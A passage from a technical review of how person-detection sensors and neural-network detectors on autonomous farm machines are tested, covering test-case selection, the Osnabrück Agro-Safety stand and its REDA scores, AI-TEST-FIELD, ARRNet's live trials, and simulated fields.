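where ρ is the target's reflectance, r is its distance, T is the share of light that gets through the air in one direction, and k is a constant of the scanner. Suppose a scanner can just detect a target with 10% reflectance at 30 m in clear air. With 2% reflectance, the range falls to 30 × √(0.02/0.10) ≈ 13 m. Dust that lets through half the light each way reduces the signal to a quarter, so a 10% target in that dust looks like a 2.5% target in clear air. Whatever the other values are, the signal weakens if the target is darker, the dust thicker or the distance greater. The weakest signal therefore comes from the darkest target at the greatest distance in the thickest permitted dust.

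For a camera, the ODD's visibility limit gives a similar starting point. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object has fallen to 2%. If visibility is 50 m and the haze is even, a person 10 m away keeps

e^(−3.91 × 10/50) ≈ 0.46

of their contrast, or just under half. A tester could aim for that value. But the cloud behind a harrow is uneven, and contrast alone does not determine whether a network recognises a crouching figure.

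Engineers need to check their expectations about interference even for the sensors themselves. Fraunhofer IEM's *Robustheit von Sensoren und Sensorsystemen gegenüber Umweltbedingungen für HochAutomatisiertes Fahren*, a report on sensors for automated cars, lists the likely interference for each type. Rain, fog, snow and a wet or dirty cover can affect cameras, lidar and radar, while glare from the sun or lamps affects only cameras and lidar. In the laboratory, the team tested five degrees of dirt and three degrees of wetness on the cover, each under eight lighting settings.

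Low sun strongly impaired both cameras and lidar, as the team had expected. Oncoming headlights did not visibly blind the lidar, so Fraunhofer IEM now gives that test a lower priority for lidar-only systems. For systems that combine a camera and lidar, it recommends paying particular attention to the transition between day and night, when low sun can affect both sensors at once. The best test for a combination of sensors is often a condition that weakens all of them, even if another condition is worse for one sensor alone.

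The project also shows how hard it is to schedule tests in worst-case conditions. The road tests began in February 2023, when there was no snow or thick fog, and consisted of five runs of about 20 minutes each. The mobile sensors therefore mainly encountered rain and light fog. A farm trial during a short harvest season would have the same difficulty.

### From a million combinations to a few dozen tests

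Once the parameters are on paper, the number of possible tests grows very quickly. For the tractor in the stubble, a developer might choose ten: the type of person (standing adult, crouching adult, standing child or crouching child), their clothing, distance and direction of approach, and the dust, sun, slope, stubble height, background and tractor speed. With only four values for each, there are

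4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations. At five minutes per test, working day and night, they would take ten years.

Happich and colleagues report that participants at an industry workshop in early 2024 judged the test cases in ISO 18497 insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines safely to market. A working group on sensor testing followed. It plans to list the attributes that affect detection and then select test cases using methods from fields such as electronics, including equivalence partitioning, orthogonal arrays and stochastic variation.

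Equivalence partitioning reduces the number of values for each parameter. The tester divides the range into classes that the system should treat alike and tests one value from each. The four values in the example already come from such a division, since stubble height, for instance, can be anything from zero to 15 cm. The tester can derive the classes for a laser scanner from the height and width of the beam, but the classes for a neural network reflect what seems similar to the tester. The network may respond quite differently to a kneeling adult who faces the tractor and one who is bent over with their back to it, even though the tester may see both as a single class.

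The other savings come from testing fewer combinations. Under pairwise coverage, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in total. A single test includes 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so the minimum is

720/45 = 16 tests.

With four values per parameter, 16 tests can cover every combination of values for any two parameters only if each combination occurs once, which is possible for at most five parameters. For ten parameters, programs that construct such test sets typically produce around 30 tests. An orthogonal array is stricter because every combination must occur equally often. For ten parameters, it takes 48 tests, with each combination occurring three times. This balance makes it easier to separate the effects of different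 parameters, such as dust and distance.

Changing one parameter at a time takes about as many tests. A baseline test and three changes to each of the ten parameters make 31. These tests identify causes clearly, as *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* recommends, but they cover only 315 of the 720 combinations of two values because they never change two parameters from the baseline at once. If the baseline is a standing adult in clear air, no test will contain a crouching child in dust.

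Pairwise testing includes that case, which combines one type of person with one level of dust, but it can miss combinations of three values. The following results, invented for illustration, might come from a set of 30 tests:

| Test | Dust | Sun | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Thick | Low | Standing adult | Detected |
| 12 | Thick | High | Crouching child | Detected |
| 23 | None | Low | Crouching child | Detected |

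The three tests cover thick dust with low sun, thick dust with a crouching child, and low sun with a crouching child. The detector passes them all, but the set need not include a test with all three conditions, which could well be the dangerous combination. Low sun shining through dust produces a bright haze close to the ground that may hide a crouching child completely. An adult's head and shoulders rise above the haze, and the child remains visible if either the dust or the low sun is absent.

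Such a gap is to be expected. Ten parameters with four values each have 7,680 combinations of three values, and one test includes 120 of them. Thirty tests can therefore cover at most 3,600, less than half. Covering them all takes at least 64 tests, and in practice usually more than 100. The developer can also add the most worrying combinations by hand, which takes little effort but works only for dangers that someone has foreseen.

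Pairwise testing has a second weakness when the system is a learned detector. The method is popular for conventional software, where a fault triggered by two settings usually appears every time they occur together. A network, however, may detect a person in nine runs out of ten and miss them in the tenth because they turned their head. A single run would then have a 90% chance of not revealing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester must run each combination 29 times, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. For 30 combinations, that makes 870 runs.

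### Does passing the hardest case cover the easier ones?

All worst-case testing relies on the inference that if a detector finds a dark-clothed child at the greatest distance in the thickest dust, it should also find a nearby adult in clear air. This requires that m(x) ≤ m(w) for every situation x in the ODD, where m(x) is the probability of a miss in situation x and w is the chosen worst case.

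For a laser scanner, it is plausible that passing the worst case means passing easier ones, because detection depends largely on one quantity, the strength of the returning signal. A scanner that detects the weakest signal in the permitted range has enough signal everywhere else in that range. Even for a laser scanner, this argument covers only missed detections, not the false alarms that dust can cause.

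Neural networks have no known comparable quantity. An image can be difficult for a network because it is unlike the training images, even if a person would find it clear. Suppose developers trained a network on thousands of dusty images of standing adults but very few images of people bending over. The network might then detect a standing adult in dust, the maker's nominal worst case, but miss a worker bending over in bright, clean air.

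The tall person in the Ag-ODD example illustrates the same problem. The software in that example mistakes the largest people for trees. A tester who thinks about size will choose a small child as the worst case, because a larger person fills more of the image, and a test with a child would never reveal the error. For such a detector, neither the smallest nor the largest person is always the hardest to detect. The result also depends on the background, since a tall figure is easier to mistake for a tree at the edge of a wood than in the middle of a bare field.

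Combinations of parameters also make the worst case harder to choose, because the hardest value of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the hardest clothing to detect depends on the background. If a tester uses only dark clothing because it was hardest to detect in a first trial on wet soil, every later result in pale straw will look better than it should.

These are reasons to doubt the assumption, but they do not show how often it fails in practice. The agricultural work on test selection includes no measurements. Felske and colleagues reason about imagined algorithms, Happich and colleagues name methods without trying them on a detector, and *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* calculates its example scores from invented data. Fraunhofer IEM studied real interference, but it used road-vehicle sensors and test targets such as a traffic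 sign and a cardboard box, and it did not test a network that had to recognise people. For a learned detector on a tractor, the assumption is therefore based on an analogy with simpler sensors.

A maker could measure directly whether the supposedly easy cases produce fewer misses. The live detection test from ARRNet (2025), a British network on the regulation of farm robots, already includes most of what this requires. An actor or obstacle moves across or into the robot's field of view, and an observer records whether the robot reports a detection, when and at what distance. The testers repeat this with different distances, angles, lighting, object types and degrees of concealment. They would then need to compare the results condition by condition.

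ARRNet's measure of success, however, is a single detection rate, the number of detections divided by the number of trials. Suppose a robot detects the person in 95 of 100 trials, and the person is partly hidden in 20 of the 100. If all five misses occurred in those 20 trials, the detection rate for partly hidden people is only 75%. The overall rate also depends on how many hard trials the tester includes, so two test sites could report different rates for identical robots.

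Comparing conditions takes many trials. If the true miss rate is 2% in the nominal worst case and 8% in a supposedly easier one, the tester needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically clear difference. That is feasible for one suspected pair of conditions, but not for thousands. Lower miss rates require more trials, and an acceptable safety function would need a rate of missed people far below both of these.

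### What a defender of worst-case testing can reply

Developers could use the detector's errors to find the worst case instead of relying on engineers to name it in advance. They would run the network on many recorded or simulated scenes, possibly with an automated search for failures, and test the hardest ones in the field. This deals with the tall person and the bending worker, provided the scenes include them. The result is the worst case found so far for one version of the network. Retraining can remove that weakness and create another, so developers have to repeat the search after every update.

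Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) can also reduce the number of parameters that matter. A tractor that works only on harvested fields, in daylight and with good visibility, has far fewer combinations of conditions to test than a combine in standing wheat. This helps with dust, sun and stubble but does little about people's posture, clothing and body size, which the maker cannot restrict and for which a learned detector is least predictable.

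The maker could also assign the safety function to a sensor for which the assumption is sound. A laser scanner would stop the tractor for anything large enough in the hazard zone, and the network would only help to plan the route. But a scanner cannot distinguish a person from a tall weed, and makers use networks largely to avoid stopping for every weed. The arrangement therefore suits bare soil or short stubble better than a standing crop. If the network can cancel a stop triggered by the scanner, the maker must still assure the network.

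The most defensible position is to claim less for worst-case testing. A failed test is conclusive because it shows that the detector misses people in a situation the maker intended to permit, but a pass is evidence only for the tested situation and those close to it. To assess the rest of the ODD, the maker can add stochastic variation, in which parameter values are chosen at random. If the detector finds the person in all of 300 randomly chosen scenes, its average miss rate over scenes of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound requires no assumption about which scenes are hard.

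Random selection can easily miss the rare dangers that worst-case tests target. If the crouching child in dust and low sun makes up one scene in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random scenes contain no such case. The maker therefore needs random scenes to find errors nobody predicted and deliberately chosen scenes to test the rare dangers somebody did predict, though both methods can still miss a rare danger that nobody predicted.

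## Measuring detection outdoors with test stands and dummies

Once the test cases are chosen, testers have to stage them outdoors. They cannot schedule thick fog or send a child in front of a moving tractor. For every trial, they also need to know the person's position, the sensor's output at that moment and the density of the fog or dust. Researchers in Osnabrück automated this work with a dummy on a motorised frame that runs in all weather. Their most detailed published measurements come from a laser scanner rather than a learned detector, but the same method applies to any sensor.

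### The Agro-Safety test stand

The Agro-Safety stand is on a farm, between a silo and a cultivated field. Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences built it with the machinery maker Strautmann and the inspection organisation TÜV. Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues designed it around one machine, Strautmann's autonomous feed mixer, which travels at no more than 2 m/s (*Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, 2021).

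Two gantries, motorised frames that move a load in two directions, share a concrete base 10 m long and 6 m wide. One carries the sensors at 2 m/s and the other carries a child-sized dummy at 2.3 m/s. Together they cover a test area up to 5.75 m long and 5.5 m wide in front of a sensor. This is large enough for the feed mixer, which would stop in 2.7 m with the delay and braking rate assumed earlier for the tractor. A tractor at 25 km/h needs about 15 m to stop, so the stand is too short to test whether a sensor would detect a person at that distance.

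Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems: six ultrasonic sensors, four lidars, three radars, a stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance from the time light takes to return. Each manufacturer adjusted its own systems to the site, so a tester's wrong settings can't explain a poor result. The systems run in three groups, one after another, because two sensors of the same kind can interfere with each other.

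A test run starts every three hours, day and night, and also when the weather station registers conditions such as rain or fog. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, count at least eight runs of three scenarios a day on 250 days, which gives more than 6,000 measurements per system. The station records rain, wind, brightness and humidity, and a separate instrument measures visibility, which both dust and fog reduce. The researchers sort visibility into eight classes, the worst being below 50 m.

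The sensor and the dummy can each be stationary or moving, and the test stand covers three of the four combinations. Meltebrink and colleagues left out a moving sensor approaching a stationary dummy, partly because the relative speed is higher when both move, and partly because the weather may change during a longer run. Higher speed is harder for a slow sensor, but for a radar the harder case may be a stationary person seen from a moving machine, which the stand does not test. The team leaves further combinations to later tests on the feed mixer itself.

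### The dummy

Standard dummies existed for public roads and for driverless vehicles on closed sites, but not for driverless machines in public places. In *Humanoider Prüfkörper zur Validierung von Sensorsystemen auf autonomen Landmaschinen*, Meltebrink, Strotdresch and colleagues (2022) therefore combined requirements from both fields. They started with a child dummy that car makers use to test emergency braking, representing a six- or seven-year-old, and changed its clothes.

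The original clothing reflects 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, the kind many laser scanners emit. A standard for driverless industrial trucks asks for only 2% to 6%. The team chose a black cotton that reflects between 1.3% and 1.9%, slightly darker than the standard requires, and checks how it ages outdoors. The change makes the test much harder for a scanner. Under the signal formula given earlier, range varies with the square root of reflectance, so going from 50% to 1.5% cuts the range to

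√(1.5/50) ≈ 0.17,

or about a sixth of its previous value.

The researchers also compared the dummy's radar echo with that of a 28-year-old man. The dummy's echo was weaker, as they expected from its smaller body, and the cotton made no significant difference. They judged the dummy's ultrasonic reflection realistic because of its clothing and rounded shape.

The dummy's speed is less demanding. It moves at 2.3 m/s, about as fast as a jogging adult, but the team cites speeds of up to 3.5 m/s for a running five-year-old. A running child could therefore reach the feed mixer sooner than the dummy does.

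These physical checks do not show that a neural network will detect the dummy as it would a child. A network might miss a stiff figure in black cotton but recognise a real child in the same place. It might also detect the dummy more easily than a child, because the dummy always stands upright with a clear outline or because the network responds to the frame that carries it. A developer could check for both errors by placing the dummy and a volunteer in the same positions in front of a parked machine and comparing the results.

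*FieldSAFE* (2017) is a public dataset of about two hours of grass mowing in Denmark, with adult and child mannequins in the field. In a separate session, four people crossed the tractor's path and at times sat or lay down. A developer can run a network on both sessions. The recordings offer more variety in people than the Agro-Safety stand, but almost none in weather, because they all come from one field on one October day.

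### How a position log becomes a detection area

The manufacturer first sets the area that a sensor should monitor, which the researchers call the specified detection area. It could be a rectangle 3 m long in front of the sensor, for example. During a run, the dummy crosses this area in zigzags, from side to side and from front to back. The control computer repeatedly stores the positions of the dummy and the sensor together with the sensor's output, which is 1 if it reports an object in the area and 0 if it does not.

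The publications give different intervals between entries. In 2021, Meltebrink and colleagues stated a shortest possible interval of 3 ms, which puts the points 6 mm apart at 2 m/s. Their 2022 paper gives 6 ms. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* gives 3 ms and up to 25,000 entries per measurement, which take 75 seconds at that interval.

Software then plots each entry at the dummy's position relative to the sensor, in green for a detection and black for none. It draws an outline around the connected green points, subtracts the areas of black points and marks small black gaps inside the outline as faults. This gives the Real Environment Detection Area (REDA), the area in which the sensor signalled a detection in that weather. If the sensor worked perfectly and without delay, the REDA would match the specified area.

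A single figure for the size of a REDA can mislead. In one example from the 2022 paper, a radar and a stereo camera each had a REDA of 20 m², but the radar's was broken into separate patches. The researchers distinguish the two by compactness,

C = 4π × area / perimeter²,

which is 1 for a circle and falls as the outline becomes longer or more ragged. The camera's REDA scored 0.82 and the radar's 0.16. Someone standing between the radar's patches would have gone undetected, even though the total area was the same.

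### Fog, delay and the laser scanner

The example measurements in the 2022 paper used a moving dummy and a stationary 2D lidar, a laser scanner that measures in a single plane. Meltebrink and colleagues compared lidar reaction times of 80 ms and 320 ms in the same weather. The REDA matched the specified area better at 80 ms. Longer reaction times usually serve to suppress brief false signals from rain or dust, so the setting that fits best in clear air may not be the best in bad weather.

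In fog with visibility below 200 m, the REDA became much larger than the specified area. The scanner was reporting detections while the dummy was still outside, and the researchers concluded that it was also detecting disturbances. Using the visibility formula from the previous section, fog with a visibility of 200 m lets through

e^(−3.91 × 5/200) ≈ 0.91

of the light over 5 m. Even at 50 m, about two thirds would get through. Unless the fog was much thicker than that, it did little to hide the dummy at such a short distance. More probably, the droplets sent back echoes of their own.

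In another measurement, fog reduced the scanner's detection area instead of enlarging it. The researchers overlaid REDAs from different weather conditions to find the area common to all of them, a display they call a REDA matrix. Of the five conditions shown, fog had the greatest effect and made the common area smaller. Individual measurements cannot establish how often fog enlarges or reduces this scanner's detection area.

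For the same reason, the common area is not yet a safe area. A point belongs to it if the scanner detected the dummy there once in each weather condition, so the scanner might still miss the dummy there on a later attempt. In 2021, the team proposed excluding any weather class in which false or missed detections occur, or combining sensors to compensate.

To flag suspicious measurements automatically, the researchers compared the sizes of 141 REDAs with the same settings and examined those more than one standard deviation from the average. In a normal distribution, about a third of measurements fall outside that range even when nothing is wrong. The average comes from the scanner's own results, so a consistently poor scanner would look normal. The method helps an engineer choose which measurements to inspect, but it does not separate safe from unsafe ones.

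None of these results measures a neural network. Meltebrink and colleagues mention artificial intelligence as something the method could test in future.

### Allowing for delay

Every sensor takes some time to report an object, and the dummy keeps moving meanwhile. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* corrects for this by comparing the output with an expected detection area instead of the specified one. If v is the relative speed of sensor and dummy, and t is the sensor's delay, the edge of the area shifts by

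s = v × t.

With the sensor moving at 2 m/s towards a dummy that approaches at 2.3 m/s, the relative speed is 4.3 m/s. A delay of 0.1 s then gives

s = 4.3 × 0.1 = 0.43 m.

The sensor should therefore report the dummy once it is 0.43 m inside the specified area. Because the shift follows the direction of movement, the evaluation includes only points recorded while the dummy moved in one direction. The same formula explains the lidar result. For a dummy moving at 2.3 m/s, the shift is 0.18 m with a reaction time of 80 ms and 0.74 m with 320 ms.

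The position of the dummy's edge is also slightly uncertain, since an arm may enter the area before the body does. The evaluation therefore discards all points in a tolerance zone along the boundary.

Both corrections are reasonable for testing whether a sensor performs as configured. They also make a slow sensor look safer than it is for the person in front of the machine. A sensor with a half-second delay can get a perfect score as long as it reports the dummy after the expected 2.15 m. The machine maker has to add that distance to the zone separately. A wide tolerance zone can also conceal late detections, because they appear at the boundary.

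The delay of a learned detector is harder to put into the formula because the detector may recognise the same person in the first image or only in the fourth. If the tester sets t to the longest delay, the expected area becomes small and slow detections count as correct. If the tester uses the average, many ordinary detections count as misses. A fair comparison of two networks needs the same maximum delay for both, based on how much delay the machine can tolerate.

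### The three scores

Each remaining point falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a detection with the dummy inside the expected area, and a false negative (FN) is a missing detection there. With the dummy outside, a detection is a false positive (FP), and no detection is a true negative (TN). From these counts, the 2024 study calculates three scores:

Reliability = TP / (TP + FN)

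Availability = TN / (TN + FP)

Usability = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Reliability is the share of points inside the area where the sensor reported something. Availability is the share of points outside the area where it correctly reported nothing, and usability is the share of all points with the right output. The study gives 84.44%, 90.96% and 88.67% as examples, but states that these are not real values. They describe an abstract drawing of a point cloud, not a sensor. The percentages are consistent with 76 of 90 points inside, 151 of 166 outside and 227 of 256 overall.

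An earlier set of percentages does come from a real measurement, made with the 2D lidar. In 2022, Meltebrink and colleagues listed 78.2% expected and 21.8% unexpected detections. These add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all detections, although the paper's own formulas divide by the points inside or outside the area. So 78.2% is the share of the scanner's detections that occurred with the dummy inside the area. It does not show how much of the time the scanner detected a dummy that was there, which the later reliability score measures.

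### What a high score can hide

The large number of points makes the scores look more precise than they are. A dummy that crosses a 3 m area at 2.3 m/s is inside for 1.3 seconds and produces about 435 points at 3 ms intervals. These points are not independent tests, because a network that evaluates three images per second makes only about four decisions in that time, and each is recorded more than 100 times. The four decisions are also related, because the images show the same dummy against nearly the same background, so the whole crossing counts as one encounter in a safety argument.

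Equal scores can also describe very different behaviour. Suppose that three sensors each observe ten such crossings and each achieve a reliability of 90%:

- One reports the dummy 0.3 m late in every crossing.
- Another reports it at once, but its output drops out for a few milliseconds at a time.
- The last works perfectly in nine crossings and never reports the dummy in the tenth.

A maker can compensate for the late sensor by enlarging the zone by 0.3 m, and brief dropouts may not matter if the machine stays stopped after a first detection. With the last sensor, the machine would run over one person in ten. A reliability score does not distinguish these cases, so the tester should also report how many crossings ended without a detection and how late the first detection came in the others.

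The usability score has a different weakness, because it depends on the share of test points outside the area. It is an average of reliability and availability, weighted by the number of points inside and outside. The 2024 study compares two example sensors, and its usability values imply that half the points lie inside. The last row of the table recalculates usability for a test with only one fifth inside.

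| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99% | 87% |
| Availability | 89% | 95% |
| Usability, half of the points inside | 94% | 91% |
| Usability, one fifth of the points inside | 91% | 93% |

Sensor A has higher usability in the original example, but Sensor B would have higher usability if the dummy took a different path that put less than a third of the points inside. Even a sensor that never detects anything would reach a usability of 95% if 95% of the points were outside. The study sensibly recommends Sensor A for an autonomous machine because of its reliability, and a machine maker has little reason to consider usability.

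Measured reliability can also be too high because the researchers assume that the dummy is the only object a sensor can detect, since the stand is fenced. This assumption fails in fog. If droplets trigger the scanner while the dummy is inside the area, the point counts as a correct detection, even if the scanner could not have detected the dummy. A sensor that always reported an object would have a reliability of 100% and an availability of zero. The 2021 plan deals with this problem by comparing the position a sensor reports with the dummy's true position, but this works only for systems that report a position.

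A run without the dummy would reveal the problem in any system. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), an automotive study of radar and lidar, included such a run for every weather condition. Its radar evaluation also kept only detections that recurred, to exclude echoes from the rain.

Nobody has yet decided what score is good enough. The 2024 Osnabrück study mentions a reliability above 90% for PL c as an example of a possible rule. The sensor that missed one person in ten completely would be at that limit, whereas PL c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. A percentage of points and a failure rate per hour measure different things, and no accepted calculation converts one into the other.

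### Making fog on demand

An outdoor stand records real combinations of fog, wind and darkness, but researchers have to wait for them. In a weather chamber, they can create the weather they want to test. The automotive study ran fog tests in a 1,260 m² indoor hall, with a stationary adult dummy at set distances from a car with radar and lidar. The team could turn both the car and the dummy and repeat each measurement in the same severe weather. Meltebrink and colleagues object that chambers test individual weather conditions and do not reproduce their combinations realistically, but in 2021 they also suggested using a chamber for weather that rarely occurs outdoors.

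In 2021, Sumi, Kim and Kodama proposed the minimum object-detectable transmittance (MOT), a measure of sensor performance in fog based on chamber tests. Transmittance is the share of light that passes through the fog. As the name indicates, the MOT is the lowest transmittance at which a sensor still detects the object, so a lower value is better. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* cites it as an example of a measure derived from tests with artificial interference.

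A machine maker could translate such a value into a visibility limit. Suppose a sensor has an MOT of 0.3 for a person 10 m away. If V is the visibility in even fog, the limit follows from

0.3 = e^(−3.91 × 10/V), so V ≈ 32 m.

The maker could then exclude visibility below 32 m, plus a margin, from the operational design domain. This calculation is useful for a sensor whose performance declines steadily as fog thickens. A single threshold does not describe false alarms from droplets. For a neural network, the thickest fog is not necessarily the hardest case, so its developers would have to test the whole range of fog densities, with several postures and backgrounds.

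### A rail track through the crops

The AI-TEST-FIELD project (2021 to September 2025) was designed with learned detectors in mind. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) led it, with Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and the machinery makers LEMKEN and Krone. According to a press release on the science news service idw at the project's start, many methods for recognising objects in fields existed, but nobody had validated them for farm conditions. DFKI's *AI-Test-Field* lists plant growth, soil, weeds, weather and the machine itself as influences on the sensor data and their interpretation.

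The site has a 100 m L-shaped rail. A carrier moves cameras and lidar along it past three plots, which can hold, for example, a row crop, grassland and fallow land. In *AI-TEST-FIELD*, Krause, Martinez and colleagues (2023) give a detection range of up to 30 m, enough for the tractor's 15 m stopping distance at 25 km/h. Because the carrier repeats the same path, the researchers can compare a dummy in young maize with the same dummy in the same place two months later.

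Two pedestrian dummies stand at surveyed positions. The software uses the carrier's position and direction to calculate where each dummy should appear in the sensor data, so nobody has to mark thousands of images by hand. Both must be measured precisely. An error of half a degree in direction moves the expected position of a dummy 30 m away by 0.26 m, about half the width of a person.

AI-TEST-FIELD stores the sensors' raw data, whereas the REDA method needs only a sensor's yes-or-no output. Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2024), in *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems*, describe software that runs several algorithms on recordings from selected conditions. This is a major advantage for learned detectors, because developers can test a retrained network on recordings of last winter's fog instead of waiting for more fog. They must keep those recordings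 out of the training data. Even then, the same two dummies always appear in the same landscape, so a network tuned until it does well on this field may do worse on another.

The team chose its test cases by analysing which conditions could trigger a failure, the approach that ISO 21448 prescribes for cars. It also ran trials on real machines during mowing and tillage. These trials are necessary because a carrier on a smooth rail does not pitch over ruts or pull an implement that raises dust.

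The published results are mostly qualitative. LEMKEN's *Sachbericht Teil I*, a short final report, concludes that the track produces repeatable datasets and that many environmental conditions affect the detection of people. Some of these conditions are rare or seasonal, so recording them was hard to plan. Detection quality also depended on the sensor, the algorithm and the combination of the two. A certificate for a network would therefore have to name the camera used in testing, and a maker who changed the camera could not rely on the old evidence alone.

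LEMKEN's report gives no detection rates, so it does not show how much fog or tall crops increased missed detections. Osnabrück's part of the project has its own final report, *Vorhaben AI-TEST-FIELD* (Stiene, Hollmeier and colleagues, 2025). Work with TÜV Nord showed that the standards give no clear basis for certifying such systems in agriculture. LEMKEN is taking the findings to a task force on sensor testing at the German machinery association VDMA.

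DFKI presented a follow-up at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2026. DFKI's *Valdemar* describes a modular mobile robot of the same name for research on plant breeding and automated field work. The exhibit also showed how AI-TEST-FIELD's methods for assessing safety and robustness are becoming part of DFKI's AI Real-World Laboratory for Agriculture. A robot that drives over rough ground could test detectors under the pitching and shaking that a rail avoids. DFKI's description includes no measured results, so VALDEMAR does not yet provide evidence about any detector.

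### Live tests with a complete robot

A developer without a gantry or a rail can still test a finished robot with people. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) sets out the live detection procedure mentioned earlier, which needs only a path 10 to 20 m long, some obstacles and an observer. The robot must pass an offline detection test before anyone tests it with real people. It can stand still during the live test, and it signals each detection with a sound or a light.

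The obstacles include a standing adult dummy, another on a trolley, cardboard boxes, an equipment trolley, and an adult volunteer in light, dark or high-visibility clothing, with or without a box. None of them represents a child. The robot does not have to distinguish a person from a box, so the procedure suits a simple laser scanner as well as a neural network.

The test conditions are mild for a field, with firm, dry ground and temperatures between 10 and 30 °C. For camera systems, ARRNet specifies light between 100 and 1,000 lux, a range taken from a standard for service robots. An overcast day commonly reaches 10,000 lux, and direct sun about 100,000. A robot could therefore pass without being tested in the glare and hard shadows of a summer afternoon, when many people are likely to be in the field.

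Under the ARRNet procedure, testers report the detection rate for each scenario and overall, but record false detections only as notes. The procedure requires no trials with an empty path, so a robot whose warning light was always on would score 100%. Mixing in a few empty trials at random would fix this with almost no extra work.

The document contains no results, and none from the live test seem to be public. It also sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. Because the robot has to pass before it moves on to ARRNet's separate tests of stopping and collision avoidance, each test site must decide for itself how many people the robot can miss and still pass.

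## Testing the detector in simulated fields

Some of the most important cases, such as a child crouching in front of a moving tractor, are never tested outdoors. Harvest trials also can't be repeated with an improved detector, because the machine cuts the crop as it goes, according to the autonomous farming page of dSPACE, a German supplier of simulation tools. In simulation, developers can use a computer model of the child and restore the wheat as often as they like.

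Simulation also saves time. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2020) compares it with field testing for Oz, a small weeding robot from the French company Naïo. A half-day field session left one or two hours for testing after the team had transported the robot to the site and set it up. A simulated campaign of 400 missions took about 24 hours.

### From a field description to a verdict

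A simulation replaces the field, the machine and the sensors with software and leaves the detector as it is. At each time step, sensor models compute what the camera, lidar or radar would record from the machine's current position. The detector processes these data as it would real data, the control software decides whether to brake, and a motion model computes how far the machine moves. The next step starts from the new position. After the run, a program checks whether the machine passed.

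Building a simulated field by hand would take too long, so developers generate it. *CropCraft* (Bertoglio, Pierre and colleagues, 2025) presents a free program for this. The user writes a short text file giving the number of rows, plant spacing, growth stage, weed density and the chance that a plant is missing. The program then places 3D plants with small random errors in position and tilt, and exports the field to Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Because the program sets the position of every plant, nobody has to label the images.

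Bertoglio and colleagues used 10,000 such images of maize to train networks that separate crops from weeds. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area. On real photographs, networks trained only on synthetic images had a sim-to-real gap of about 10% by this measure, compared with about 20% for earlier synthetic data. *Self-Supervised Data Generation for Precision Agriculture* (2025) instead pastes photographs of real crops into simulated scenes, after rotating and scaling them to fit.

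Both projects are about plants. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to generate farm scenes for detecting people, who make the task harder. A worker who kneels in wheat bends the stalks and leaves a hollow, but CropCraft's plants do not yet deform, so upright stalks would pass through a simulated worker's body. A pasted photograph of a real person would look more natural, but the developer would still have to add the shadow and put some of the stalks in front of the person.

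The machine needs its own model because its movement affects its stopping distance and what its sensors can see. CARLA, an open-source simulator for automated cars, assumes paved roads. *Let's go off-road!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2023), a post on the CARLA website, describes how the Austrian company AVL adapted it for an autonomous tractor. AVL linked CARLA to a separate vehicle dynamics program that includes a model of tyres on soft soil. The two programs exchange each wheel's contact position. When a front wheel drops into a rut, the simulated tractor pitches and its sensors tilt with it.

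Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a run passes, which they call the oracle. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar, 2026) uses measures such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian and the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes. For a field machine, the natural rule is the one in ISO 18497, that the machine must reach a safe state before anyone enters the hazard zone. The program has to measure this from the outline of the machine and its implement. In the Oz study, it used only the robot's centre point, so a reported overshoot of one or two centimetres meant that the robot's body was tens of centimetres over the line. On a tractor with a wide implement, the same shortcut would ignore several metres of the implement on each side.

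### What sensor models must reproduce

A simulated sensor that closely matches the real one in clear air can be useless in dust. The table lists the main effects a model must include for tests in bad conditions to be valid.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Lower contrast, and light scattered by the cloud | False echoes from the cloud, weaker echoes from behind it | Usually little effect |
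| Rain | Drops on the lens, darker wet surfaces | Echoes from drops, water on the cover | Echoes from drops, some loss of signal |
| Glare | Overexposed areas, reflections inside the lens | Stray light that hides weak echoes | None |
| Foliage | Broken outlines, moving shadows | Beams that hit both leaves and person | Echoes from leaves, especially wet ones |

Camera models use the same rendering methods as computer games. The program works out how much light each surface sends towards the camera, then adds the effects of the lens, the exposure and electronic noise. For dust, a simple formula gives the brightness of each pixel:

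I = J·t + A·(1 − t),

where J is the brightness in clear air, t is the share of light that gets through the dust, and A is the brightness of the dust itself. Suppose a person has a brightness of 20 and the stubble behind them 120, and t is 0.3. If the dust has a brightness of 100, the person appears at 76 and the stubble at 106, so the person is 28% darker than the background. With low sun behind the cloud, A might rise to 240. The values become 174 and 204, and the difference shrinks to 15%. A model that merely fades the image and ignores the light on the dust would miss this effect, and with it the crouching child in dust and low sun from the earlier example.

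Lidar models usually rely on ray casting. In *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024), for instance, the simulator traces a straight line at each beam angle and checks whether it hits a surface within the sensor's range. Unless the developer adds dust to the calculation, the line passes through a dust cloud, and the simulated lidar has an unobstructed view of anyone behind it.

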